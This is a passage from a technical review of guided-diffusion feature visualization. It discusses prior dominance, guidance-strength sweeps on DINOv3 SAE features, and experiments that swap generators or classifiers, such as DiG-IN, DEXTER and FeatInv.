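EnergyDPS therefore has a stopping rule that leaves out the guidance term at any step where the activation exceeds a cap, which Zhou and colleagues set relative to the activation they want to reach. Guidance resumes if the activation later falls below the cap. They introduced the rule to stop occasional extreme activations from dominating the guidance.

While guidance is off, the prior alone determines how the image develops. Two runs can therefore finish with the same activation after very different amounts of guidance. One may reach the cap early, after which the prior fills in the rest of the image, while the other needs guidance at every step.

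The cap also changes the ideal target. The sampler is in effect approximating the prior reweighted by exp(β × min(activation, cap)). In the earlier example with dunes and beaches, a cap of 2 would give both the same weight. Even at β = 5, the images would be 95% beaches and 5% dunes, compared with 12% beaches and 88% dunes without the cap. A low cap thus has the same weakness as a hard threshold, where the proportions among images that pass depend only on the prior. Zhou and colleagues aimed for the activation of the strongest natural exemplars, so their cap should have a milder effect, but the chosen level still affects what viewers see.

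### Two opposite failures

Guidance can be too weak or come too late to change the scene, which results in prior dominance. The plug-in estimate makes this more likely for units that respond to rare scenes, because it guides the sample too weakly while those scenes are improbable.

Guidance can also raise the activation through patterns that people cannot interpret. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, note that classifier guidance is sensitive to the classifier's errors and produces artefacts at high strength. Zhou and colleagues found a mild form of this, repetitive textures. Combining a feature's average and largest responses helped suppress them. The generator may also be part of the problem. Strong guidance can move the noisy image into regions that the generator's training rarely covered, where, as Burns and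 Fridovich-Keil point out, its output is unpredictable.

These failures call for opposite adjustments of β, but they can occur in the same image. The scene may come from the prior and the activation from a faint pattern on top of it, much like the ladybird image that a classifier labelled a weevil.

### Evidence that the classifier dominates

In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (AAAI 2026) appear to conclude the opposite, that the classifier dominates guided generation. They study classifier guidance, in which a classifier trained on noisy images steers the generator toward a chosen class.

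Most of the analysis uses one-dimensional data. In the main experiment, one class clusters around −1 and the other around +1, so the decision boundary, where the classifier assigns both classes equal probability, is near 0. Zhao and Schwing trained one generator without class labels and two classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear. They then ran the generator with each classifier at three guidance scales, always from the same starting noise, so any difference between the two sets of paths had to come from the classifier.

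The paths differed greatly, and they bent further away from the decision boundary as the scale rose. Zhao and Schwing conclude that the classifier's characteristics dominate the result, and that guidance works by keeping samples out of regions where the classes are hard to tell apart. This would explain why large scales give clear examples of a class. Classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier, bent the paths in the same way.

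They also question the derivation of classifier guidance, which assumes that noise affects an image in the same way whether or not we know its class. They compared a generator trained with class labels against an unlabelled generator plus a classifier, using 20,000 samples from shared starting noise, and the two disagreed. This is weak evidence against the assumption, which holds in a standard diffusion model because the added noise doesn't depend on the label. Imperfect training or the finite number of steps more likely caused the disagreement.

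When the classes hardly overlap, every clean example has a class probability close to 0 or 1. Raising that probability to the fourth power barely changes it, so the ideal tilted distribution is nearly the same at a guidance scale of 4 as at a scale of 1. But the sampler still applies four times as much guidance at every noisy step, where the class is uncertain. At least some of the bending at large scales is therefore a departure from the tilted distribution.

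Decision boundaries are hard to locate in images, so Zhao and Schwing tested their account indirectly. They reasoned that if poor samples gather near the boundaries, moving them toward real data should improve quality. They trained a second model to move each generated sample toward one of its nearest real neighbours. On two-dimensional data this brought samples much closer to the real ones, and on handwritten digits it made the images match their labels better.

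On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correction lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated with real images and is lower when they are more alike. With classifier-free guidance at a scale of 2.25, FID fell from 8.0 to 5.8, and at 2.75 it fell from 10.8 to 6.2. The results on ImageNet were unsatisfactory because different ways of measuring similarity gave very different neighbours.

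These tests are weak evidence about boundaries, since moving bad samples toward real images should help whether or not they lie near a boundary. The first abstract of Zhao and Schwing (2025) presented the boundary account as a general finding, but the published abstract limits it to one-dimensional data and describes the image experiments as validation.

### Whether this conflicts with prior dominance

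The finding is compatible with prior dominance because the main experiment leaves almost nothing for the prior alone to determine. Each sample is a single number, and the classifier measures that number. In an image, as in the earlier example with 10,000 numbers, a different classifier could completely change the one property it measures while the generator still determined the rest. Zhao and Schwing also kept the generator fixed, so their experiment cannot show how much a different generator would have changed the samples.

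Class guidance at large scales also favours the classifier in other ways. Their classifiers were trained on noisy inputs, so they could guide sampling from the first steps, while most vision models under study were trained only on clean images. A class also usually corresponds to a whole object or scene, whereas a hidden unit may respond to a texture or a small part. Most hidden units have no decision boundary to move away from. The gradient of a class's log-probability fades as the probability approaches 1, but a hidden unit's activation may keep rising, which is one reason EnergyDPS needs a cap.

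The study does support the narrower point that changing the guiding model can greatly alter a visualization even when the generator and the noise stay the same. But some of that change may reflect how the guiding model behaves on noisy or blurred inputs, which a visualization is not supposed to show.

### Distortion in high dimensions

Researchers have studied theoretically whether distortions like these disappear in data as complex as images. Their work concerns classifier-free guidance, in which the generator makes one prediction with the class or prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. In simple low-dimensional cases, this moves samples beyond the centre of the class and makes them less varied. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that guidance produces the correct distribution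 in sufficiently high dimensions.

Ventura and colleagues show that the distortion from guidance depends on the number of classes. They analysed data with one normally distributed cluster per class and assumed that the generator had learned the scores perfectly. Guidance distorts the sampling path at first, but stops doing so once the noisy image is clearly closer to one cluster than to the others. The remaining steps can then correct the error. If the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension, the image reaches this point early enough for the distortion to vanish. If the number grows exponentially, the image reaches it too late or never. When classes form a continuum, some distortion remains in any dimension.

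For clusters with a variance of 0.5 and a guidance weight of 3, their formulas imply that guidance at the end of the distorted phase can pull samples toward a cluster centred a third further out than the true class centre, with only a third of the correct variance. They found the same tendencies in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image generator, using 20 images for each of 50 prompts. As the guidance weight rose, the images moved away from the average for their prompt and became more alike.

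The theory measures distortion against the ordinary class distribution rather than a tilted one, so some of the overshoot is what users intend when they raise the guidance weight. It also doesn't cover EnergyDPS, whose generator takes no class or prompt. It is more relevant to methods that search for a prompt or adjust a text-conditioned generator's inputs, as DiG-IN does. If such a generator uses strong classifier-free guidance, its images for a prompt may be unusually typical and similar to one another before the unit has any influence.

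## Experiments that vary guidance strength

Real samplers only approximate the tilted distribution, so researchers have to measure how images change as the unit gains weight relative to the prior. A strength sweep does this by keeping the generator and unit fixed, making images at several guidance strengths, and recording the unit's activation and the images' distance from unguided samples at each strength. If the images stayed close to unguided samples even at high activations, the prior would be supplying almost all of their content.

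### The sweep on feature 81

Zhou and colleagues varied the guidance strength for one SAE feature of DINOv3, number 81, whose images suggest heart shapes. They generated 2,000 unguided samples as a reference set, a second unguided set for comparison, and 2,000 guided images at each of three strengths. They measured each set's kernel inception distance (KID) from the reference set. KID compares how an image-recognition network represents the two sets. It is close to 0 when the sets come from the same distribution and rises when they differ in content, style or variety.

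| Images | Mean activation | KID from the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Second unguided set | 0.00123 | 0.32 |
| Guided, weakest | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Guided, middle | 10.28 | 49.47 |
| Guided, strongest | 16.17 | 64.66 |

The first row shows how much two unguided sets differ by chance. Even the weakest guidance produced a KID about 90 times as large, so the guided images differ from the generator's unguided output by more than chance. KID is usually well below 1, so these values are probably multiplied by a constant and are comparable only with one another.

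A mean activation of 6.17 could come from guidance working on some runs and failing on the rest, but the measured KID values are too high for that. KID is a squared distance between the average feature representations of two sets of images. If 38% of the weakest set resembled the strongest set and the other 62% were ordinary unguided samples, the mean activation would match, but KID would be 0.38² × 64.66, or about 9. The same calculation for the middle level gives about 26, and both figures are far below the measured values.

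KID rose by about 4.8 per unit of activation up to the middle level, and by only 2.6 per unit after that. In the ideal case, KL divergence rises more steeply as activation increases. The two results are compatible because KL measures how rare the images are under the prior, while KID measures how different they look from unguided samples. Once the images look quite unlike unguided samples, rarer ones need not look more different. The sweep has no level between 0 and 6, so it doesn't show how much guidance it takes before the images begin to change.

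Zhou and colleagues also tested single images. They started from a reference image, generated samples for feature 81 at increasing strengths, and measured each sample's LPIPS distance from the reference, which approximates how different two images look to a person. LPIPS rose with the activation. This adds to the KID result, which could have come from a change in the proportions of different kinds of picture. But two unguided samples with different seeds also look very different, and measuring the LPIPS between them would show whether guidance changes a picture more than a new seed does.

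### Meaning, selection and artefacts

Distance from the prior can grow for reasons that have little to do with what a unit detects. For example, 2,000 nearly identical pictures of a dog would have a high KID even if the generator often drew such dogs without guidance. Repeated textures and oversaturated colours would also raise the KID.

An experiment in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that guidance can move images away from the prior even when the target unit is arbitrary. The researchers replaced the last layer of an ImageNet classifier with random weights that produced a single number, then guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward higher values of that number. Stronger guidance reached higher values, and as the number rose, the images changed from realistic photographs with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylized pictures. The random layer used features that the rest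 of the classifier had learned, but it was not trained to detect anything itself. An increase in both a unit's activation and the images' distance from the prior is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a clear meaning.

The feature-81 sweep also doesn't test whether another unit would have given much the same images, which is the defining question for prior dominance. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares units in a sweep of its own. Its method first makes a starting image by amplifying a chosen channel inside Stable Diffusion, and the sweep varied the amplification from 1 to 1,000. At 10, one channel gave a house-like pattern that seemed meaningful, but unrelated channels gave the same pattern with the same seed, so the house came from the seed. At 50 and 100, the channels gave more distinct structures, such as leaves and crowds, and at 1,000 they gave noise or flat colour.

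The useful range differed for SAE features. Most had no visible effect until the strength reached 500 or 1,000. A fixed strength can therefore be too weak for one unit and too strong for another.

Feature 81 may also be unusual. Zhou and colleagues use it elsewhere as an example of a feature with readable images, and heart shapes are presumably rare in ImageNet photographs, so activating it would push the generator far from its usual output. A feature that responds to grass or fur might activate highly on images the generator often produces, and its KID could rise much less. We can't tell from one sweep which pattern is typical.

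### Earlier sweeps with classifiers and model neurons

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reports the best-known early sweep, in which a classifier trained on noisy images guided an ImageNet generator. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probability was nearly 100% and the pictures were much more convincing. For example, images guided toward "Pembroke Welsh corgi" were mostly recognizable as corgis only at the higher scale.

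In this special case, a scale of 1 should in theory produce the correct distribution for the class, so the failure came from the trained networks or the sampler. The result also shows that an image can receive a fairly high class probability even when its content comes mostly from the prior. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, later pointed out that classifier guidance can be seen as an adversarial attack on the classifier, which can raise the class probability without producing the right visible content.

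Dhariwal and Nichol measured quality with FID and also reported recall, roughly the share of real images that the generated set covers.

| Guidance scale | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 26.21 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 33.03 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 12.00 | 0.44 |

Strong guidance brought the images closer to the reference in Dhariwal and Nichol's experiment but moved them away from it in the feature-81 sweep, because the references differed. Dhariwal and Nichol compared their images with real photographs of all the classes, while Zhou and colleagues compared theirs with the generator's unguided output. Images from an imperfect generator can move away from its prior and toward real photographs at the same time, so researchers have to state which distance a sweep measures.

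The fall in recall shows that the images also became less varied. When the generator itself received the class label, FID was better at a scale of 1 (4.59) than at a scale of 10 (9.11). The best strength therefore depends on how much information about the target the generator already receives.

Two years later, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues tested four guidance strengths on models of 150 neurons from a visual area of the macaque brain (*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, 2023). The predicted responses rose with guidance strength. The sample is much broader than one feature, but they generated each image from three seeds and kept only the version with the highest response. That is reasonable when the aim is to excite a neuron, but it hides how often guidance fails.

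### The tennis court and the tennis ball

A single distance doesn't capture every change in a visualization's content during a sweep. For another DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues arrange the guided images in order of activation. At lower activations, the images show green, court-like surfaces and line markings, usually without a clear ball. At higher activations, they consistently show a prominent tennis ball in more varied surroundings.

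A viewer who saw only the low-activation images would probably call this a tennis-court feature and expect it to respond to an empty court but not to a ball on a carpet. A viewer who saw only the high-activation images would call it a ball feature and expect the opposite. Each would have several consistent images as evidence, and seeing more at the same strength would only make them more confident.

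The ideal theory predicts such a change if the unit responds to both courts and balls, but more strongly to balls, and the generator draws courts more often. Balls then overtake courts as β rises, as dunes overtook beaches in the earlier sand example.

The court could also come entirely from the prior, since photographs of tennis balls often include a court. The activations of individual images help separate these explanations. If images of courts with no visible ball activate the feature far more than ordinary unguided samples do, the feature is responding to something in those images. If only the images with balls have high activations, the court is more likely to be background. The varied surroundings at high activations suggest that when a ball is present, the feature can activate strongly without a court.

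The sampler may also contribute. A broad green surface survives the blur of early denoising better than a small ball, so weak guidance might produce courts even if the unit responds much more strongly to balls.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that extreme activations can overemphasize one part of what a feature responds to. The same problem affects natural exemplars, because researchers usually look only at the few images with the highest activations. But the tennis feature is only one example, and nobody has measured how many features change in this way.

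### How the sampler changes the trade-off

The relation between activation and image quality also depends on the sampling method. *DiffRGD* (Liao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a related task, using a segmentation network to guide a face generator. The network labels parts of a face, such as the hair, eyes and skin, and the generator had to make a new face whose labelled regions matched those of a reference photograph.

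The experiment compared the paper's own sampler, DiffRGD, with an older one, DSG, on 100 images. The measure of agreement was mean intersection over union, on which a perfect match scores 1. It is the area where the two label maps overlap divided by the total area that either map covers, calculated for each part of the face and then averaged.

| Sampler | Strength setting | Agreement with target | FID (lower is better) |
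|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.05 | 0.53 | 95.69 |
| DSG | 0.1 | 0.76 | 110.00 |
| DSG | 0.2 | 0.90 | 157.82 |
| DSG | 0.3 | 0.93 | 248.77 |
| DiffRGD | 10 | 0.74 | 80.73 |
| DiffRGD | 30 | 0.82 | 89.03 |
| DiffRGD | 50 | 0.84 | 93.47 |
| DiffRGD | 100 | 0.86 | 108.33 |

With DSG, raising the agreement from 0.53 to 0.93 increased FID from 95.69 to 248.77. Most of that increase, 91 points, came with the last 0.03 of agreement. FID rose more slowly with DiffRGD. At an FID of about 110, DiffRGD reached an agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for DSG. Both methods were tested on the same task, so the difference comes from how they apply guidance.

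DSG and DiffRGD define guidance strength differently, so their settings are not comparable. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced DSG to allow larger guidance steps without pushing the noisy image outside the range the generator was trained on. At each denoising step, DSG mixes the usual random noise with a step along the gradient, then rescales the result to the normal size of the noise. Its strength is the gradient's share of the mixture. DiffRGD also keeps the size of the noise fixed, but it turns the noise toward the target in three smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. Its strength sets the size of those steps.

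The comparison has some weaknesses. Liao and colleagues tested their own method against their own implementation of DSG and did not push DiffRGD beyond an agreement of 0.86, so part of its curve is missing. FID is also unreliable with only 100 images. The same segmentation network appears to have both guided and scored the faces, so some of the agreement could come from patterns that affect the network but not a human viewer. Still, the gap at similar FID is large enough to suggest that a trade-off curve depends on more than the unit and the generator.

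This limits what we can infer from the KID of 64.66 for feature 81. Another sampler might reach the same activation with images closer to the prior. Liao and colleagues also measured the noise in guided images during sampling. Late in the process, the average squared noise was 1.80 times the expected value with DPS, on which EnergyDPS is based, and 1.37 times with DiffRGD. They did not test units inside a vision model, but similar excess noise could explain some of the distance that Zhou and colleagues measured.

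The kind of failure also depends on the guidance method. *Guiding a diffusion model using sliding windows* (2024) compared three methods on ImageNet pictures made from the same starting noise. High guidance weights reduced variety with two methods and caused artefacts with the third. Only the third clearly preserved the original composition, such as the arrangement of a box of fruit. A layout that persists across a sweep of guidance weights may therefore reflect the guidance method as well as a strong prior.

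### Reporting a strength sweep

For each guidance strength, a useful report of a sweep gives the achieved activation, the distance from the prior, and several images. The value of β is not enough, because its effect depends on the sampler's step sizes and on any cap that switches guidance off. The report should give the spread of the activation as well as its mean, since consistent images can have the same mean as a mixture of successes and failures.

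Measuring distance from the prior requires a baseline like the second unguided set in the feature-81 sweep. The report should also state the distance measure and the number of images. For small sets, LPIPS between each guided image and the unguided sample with the same seed is more practical than KID, which needs many images to be precise.

A sweep should use the same seeds at every guidance strength, starting at β = 0, and show each image's activation beside it. Choosing the seeds in advance prevents researchers from showing only the successes. The strengths should be close enough together to reveal a change like the one from courts to balls, and should increase until activations are about as high as those of strong natural exemplars. Repeating the sweep with the same seeds and an unrelated unit would expose patterns like the house in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*.

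Scoring the images with a second model of the same unit, where one exists, helps detect artefacts. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did this with two architectures that predicted the same neurons. Images made with one architecture had an average predicted response of 11.76 on a separately trained copy of it, but 6.53 on the other architecture. If a unit's activation keeps rising with guidance strength but the second model's score does not, the increase probably comes from quirks of the first model. The check is harder for an SAE feature, which has no ready-made counterpart in another network.

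Computing time is the main obstacle to large sweeps. EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image, so the 6,000 guided images for feature 81 would take 160 hours on one GPU. A sweep with 16 seeds at each of four strengths would take less than two hours, which is practical for a few important units but not for every feature in an SAE.

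## Experiments that replace the generator or the classifier

Every image in a strength sweep comes from the same generator and classifier. To find out which of them a detail comes from, we can replace one and keep the other. If a neuron's visualization still shows sand with a different generator, the sand probably reflects the neuron. If the sand is still there when we replace the classifier instead, it probably came from the generator or the prompt.

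Both inferences can fail when the replacement resembles the original. Two generators trained on photographs will both tend to draw sea next to sand, so the sea can remain after the swap even if it has no effect on the neuron. Two classifiers trained on ImageNet may both have learned to detect sand. Content that disappears is easier to interpret. If the sea disappears with a new generator and the neuron's activation stays as high, the sea isn't necessary for that activation.

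The earlier example of a unit that responds to sand shows what to expect in the ideal case. The original generator draws dunes 1% of the time and beaches 20% of the time. Suppose a replacement draws each 5% of the time, and we guide both generators with β = 1.

| Generator | Dunes | Beaches | Other scenes | Any sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 60% | 32% | 68% |
| Replacement | 44% | 16% | 40% | 60% |

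The share of images with sand hardly changes, but the share with beaches falls from 60% to 16%. Someone who saw only the first set would probably say the unit responds to beaches. Comparing the two sets would show them that the common feature is sand.

For a fair swap, images from both generators also have to reach about the same activation. Otherwise, they may differ only because guidance worked better with one generator. The comparison should use sets of images, because the same random seed generally gives unrelated images in generators trained on different data.

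### A generator that draws only faces

Zhou and colleagues ran EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen SAE features of DINOv3, first with its usual ImageNet generator and then with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They scored the results with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two programs that rate image quality without a reference image.

| Generator's training data | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
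| ImageNet | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| Faces | 0.479 | 6.74 |

They conclude from the lower QualiCLIP score that a narrow prior can distort an explanation, and that people should interpret any visualization relative to the prior that produced it. The advice is sound, but these scores are weak evidence for it because they measure image quality, not whether the content changed. Both metrics rate one image at a time, without any information about the unit. A hundred sharp, nearly identical portraits would score well even if they revealed nothing about the features. The almost constant NRQM therefore doesn't show that the two generators produced similar content.

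The fall in QualiCLIP is also small compared with the differences between layers. With the ImageNet generator, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on features from layer 5, 0.579 on layer 20 and 0.428 on layer 25.

Zhou and colleagues report no activations for the face generator, which makes the result harder to interpret. Their feature 9863 seems to respond to wings, and a face generator may never produce anything that excites it. The sampler could then produce ordinary faces with a low activation or force the activation up with artefacts, and a quality score can't reliably distinguish these outcomes.

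A better test would compare how people describe the images from the two generators. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked raters to describe what four images of a feature had in common. If raters gave similar descriptions for both generators, such as "wings" for one and "feathery hair" for the other, what the descriptions shared would be good evidence about the feature.

### Adding a prompt or a reference image

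Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when guidance has an extra goal. The ideal distribution then becomes

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x) + η f(x))

The new term f(x) measures how well the image meets the extra goal, and η is the goal's weight. Because the terms multiply, we can treat p(x) exp(η f(x)) as a new prior. In the ideal case, adding a goal is therefore the same as replacing the generator with one that is more likely to produce images that meet the goal.

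In one test, Zhou and colleagues kept the unit's activation roughly constant and varied how well the image matched a target text prompt describing a great white shark in clear blue water. They measured the match with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption.

| Unit's activation | Match with the shark prompt |
|---|---|
| 16.80 | 4.21 |
| 16.67 | 10.14 |
| 17.74 | 31.34 |
| 16.07 | 40.80 |

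The match rose almost tenfold and the subject of the images changed markedly, while the activations stayed within about 10% of one another. In a related test, the goal was to resemble a reference picture pixel by pixel. As the influence of this goal grew, the images reproduced the reference more closely, and the activation again stayed nearly constant.

Very different pictures can thus activate a unit equally, so a high activation doesn't show that the unit determined the subject. Zhou and colleagues argue more narrowly that an external goal changes what the visualization explains, which is appropriate for studying how a model handles a named class but misleading for a hidden unit. However, the ordinary prior enters the formula in the same way as the external goal. If a shark prompt can determine the subject without lowering the activation, so can a generator's bias toward beaches.

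The theory also lets us calculate how much such a takeover increases the KL divergence from the prior. Suppose one guided image in 1,000 would have shown a shark anyway, and sharks excite the unit as much as the other guided images do. Requiring a shark in every image then adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the divergence. For comparison, raising β from 0 to 5 in the sand example added 3.9.

The tests involve only a few images and don't show which part of each picture activates the unit. The activation could come from a small patch beside the shark or from a faint adversarial pattern. The reference image might also have activated the unit before guidance began. Running the sampler with the extra goal but with β = 0 would show how strongly a plain shark activates the unit. If it barely does and the guided shark activates it strongly, the difference between the two pictures must be responsible,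 and the injected prompt becomes a useful way to isolate the unit's contribution.

### Images that a text prompt can reach

Some methods restrict the generator much more because they can change only the text it receives. *DEXTER* uses a language model to fill the blanks in a fixed sentence, and Stable Diffusion turns the completed sentence into an image. *DEXTER* then measures the unit's activation in the vision model on that image, adjusts a set of numbers that influence which words the language model produces, and repeats the process.

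Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on feature 9863, which suggests wings. Its best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while three other methods reached between 14.7 and 16.5. In their view, DEXTER failed because many SAE features respond to visual details that are hard to put into words. They also prove that when the search is restricted to prompts, the best prompt's distribution at a given activation is further from the prior than the ideal tilted distribution is, by at least the KL divergence between those two distributions.

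The limits of language are probably not the whole explanation. DiffExplainer, an earlier method, also steers Stable Diffusion through its text input, but it optimizes vectors that need not correspond to actual words. It reached 16.5 on the same feature. Stable Diffusion could therefore draw images that activate the feature, and the obstacle for DEXTER was either the restriction to real words or the difficulty of searching among them. A search problem is plausible because *DEXTER* describes a training signal so weak that the method needed an additional one to work. The evidence is also thin. Zhou and colleagues report one run on one feature, and they were promoting a competing method.

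DEXTER's image for this feature shows prior dominance. It may look natural, but at an activation of 1.4 it contains little that the feature responds to, so its content comes mainly from the prompt and the generator. The problem is harder to detect when the activation is high. Across 100 features, Zhou and colleagues found that DiffExplainer's images reached high activations but often showed different subjects from the dataset images that activated the features most strongly and from the other methods' images.

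### Failures inherited from the generator

Replacing the generator can also expose mistakes made by the original one. Augustin and colleagues list several such mistakes in images from their method, DiG-IN, which uses Stable Diffusion. Their images for one neuron contain malformed hands and feet, which Stable Diffusion is known to draw badly. A viewer who didn't know this might conclude that the neuron responds to distorted limbs. If a generator that draws hands and feet correctly reached the same activation, that would show the distortion isn't needed.

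Gaps in what the generator has learned are harder to notice, because the output doesn't show which images are missing. Augustin and colleagues point out that if Stable Diffusion hasn't learned a concept at all, their method may miss classifier weaknesses that involve it. They did not encounter such a case, but a researcher would have trouble recognizing one.

They encountered a partial gap when they edited a photograph to show a Clumber spaniel. The generator did not associate "Clumber" with a dog breed and drew a person instead. Guidance from the classifier restored the background but never produced the dog. They also tried to turn a polar bear into an American black bear. Changing the words in the prompt altered the whole composition, and the classifier's guidance did not restore the original layout.

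In both cases, the text input had determined much of the image before the classifier had any influence, and 20 optimization steps were too few to undo this. Starting from several different prompts would show how often this happens. If each result keeps the subject of its starting prompt, the classifier has contributed little to that subject.

### Classifiers trained on altered images

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier to test whether the realistic structure in their images came from the neurons or from the learned generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. To make the altered copies, they cut images into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped colour channels for another, and blurred images for the third. They used the same generator, trained only on ordinary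 photographs, with all three networks.

The visualizations reflected the training data. Units for ordinary classes produced coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail, while those for altered classes produced cut-up objects, unnatural colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. Since the ordinary and altered classes shared a network, its architecture and overall training quality can't explain the difference. The experiment shows that a learned prior does not necessarily hide a classifier's unnatural features.

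A follow-up tested why visualizations of some classes, such as school buses, tended to show off-centre fragments instead of a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes, moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into separate new classes, and trained another network. Visualizations of the new classes showed complete objects, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. In the original data, only 2% of the school bus photographs had a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps, which had always produced good images. The fragments therefore came from the classifier's training data, not from a weakness of the generator.

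These are among the cleanest swaps in the literature because the researchers knew exactly how the classifiers differed. But the alterations were large and affected every image in a class, so the experiments don't show whether a subtler association, such as one between lawn mowers and grass, would be visible. Nguyen and colleagues also judged the results by eye, and their generator produced each image in one pass from a code that the method could adjust freely. A diffusion model instead corrects the image at every step, which might turn a cut-up object back into a whole one. Repeating the experiment with a diffusion model would test this.

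The same work shows that image quality can depend on how well the generator suits the classifier. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the internal features of one network, CaffeNet. It produced its best images when visualizing CaffeNet itself and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet, although both were similar or better classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the mismatch in architecture as the cause, but add that gradients may propagate less well through deeper networks. In either case, a blurry image after a swap would not mean that the new classifier had learned blurry features.

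### The same photograph under four classifiers

Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model to edit photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a new class. They repeated each edit with four classifiers: ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L, ConvNeXt-V2-H and EVA02-L. The four differ in architecture and pretraining data, but all were fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Each edit began with a caption of the photograph. The method replaced the old class name with the new one, and Stable Diffusion redrew the picture from the changed caption. The method then adjusted the generator's inputs to raise the classifier's confidence, with a penalty for changing the background.

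The choice of classifier often strongly affected the finished image, so the classifier contributed visible content even though the prompt already named the target class. The prompt alone can also leave the classifier's confidence in that class near zero. When a changed caption turned a Walker hound into a redbone, another breed of hound, confidence in the new class was 0.00 until optimization raised it to 0.99. For a cabbage turned into a cauliflower, optimization raised it from 0.02 to 0.99.

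The similarities among the four versions are harder to interpret, because they could come from the caption, the original photograph, the generator or knowledge that all four classifiers share. The differences also need a baseline, because the optimization uses random crops of the image with added noise, so two runs with the same classifier could differ too. Repeating each edit several times with one classifier would show how much variation to expect by chance, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

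### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Another experiment by Augustin and colleagues avoids much of this ambiguity by using two classifiers at once. It looks for an image that one classifier assigns to a class with high confidence and the other does not. The method maximizes

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where the two terms are the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to class y. Raising a feature that both classifiers value equally gains nothing, so the changes should reflect what separates them.

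One experiment compared a standard vision transformer with one trained to resist adversarial examples. Both usually recognized the starting image, which Stable Diffusion generated from a prompt naming the class. The method then altered the image to raise the robust model's confidence and lower the standard model's. The objects kept their shapes but became smooth and cartoon-like, with little texture, and the standard model's confidence dropped to zero. When the method did the reverse, the images gained texture and the shapes changed considerably.

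Both results fit earlier findings that robust models rely more on shape. With the same starting image and generator, reversing the objective reversed the effect, so the prior alone can't explain the change. However, the method exaggerates differences and doesn't show what either classifier responds to in ordinary photographs.

Augustin and colleagues searched for images that a CLIP-based classifier accepted and a standard ImageNet classifier, ConvNeXt-B, rejected. CLIP recognizes a class by comparing the image with the class name, and the search revealed errors that follow from the wording of those names. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer gave much the same errors, which indicates that they come from CLIP and not from ConvNeXt-B.

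They then looked for real photographs of the same things. Many pictures of arch bridges and of spoons on wooden tables produced the same mistakes. CLIP also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges. These checks are stronger evidence than another generated image because they didn't involve a generator. They were less conclusive for waffles, some of which ConvNeXt-B also labelled as waffle irons, and for "space bar", for which they found only a few suitable pictures.

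### Rebuilding a photograph from a classifier's features

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) replaces the classifier in a different way. It takes a photograph's features from a classifier's last spatial layer and trains an add-on to a diffusion model to draw an image with similar features, rather than maximizing a unit. The prompt is generic, so information about the photograph has to come from the classifier.

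Reconstructions from two newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, closely matched the original photographs, including their colours and fine details. Those from ResNet50, an older network, usually had the right subject and layout but less accurate colours and textures. This suggests that the generator filled in more of the picture when the classifier's features contained less information about it.

Swapping the classifier also changes part of the generator, because each classifier needs its own add-on, trained for two to three days. The classifiers also take images of different sizes, between 224 and 384 pixels across. A less accurate reconstruction from ResNet50 may mean that the classifier discards colour information, or that its add-on did not learn to use it.

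Neukirch and colleagues also tested whether the other classifiers could recognize the images. They reconstructed 10,000 photographs from each network's features and checked how often each classifier's top prediction for a reconstruction matched the prediction for the original. As a baseline, they generated 10,000 images from prompts that named only a class, and counted how often the classifier predicted that class.

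| Source of the image | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 features | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt features | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 features | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| Class name only | 68% | 71% | 72% |

The scores depend more on which network supplied the features than on which one classified the result. The reconstructions therefore contain content that all three networks recognize, and not just patterns that one of them misclassifies. But the baseline does nearly as well as the newer networks' reconstructions and better than ResNet50's. A correct classification is poor evidence that a generator used a classifier's features, because the generator can draw a typical member of the class without them. Agreement on layout and colour is better evidence, since a class name doesn't specify either.

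Neukirch and colleagues also averaged the features over all positions in the image before passing them to the generator, which left it with too little information. The proportion of matching predictions fell to about 20%, but the images were still about as realistic as those from prompts naming a class, because the generator had filled in what was missing with plausible content.

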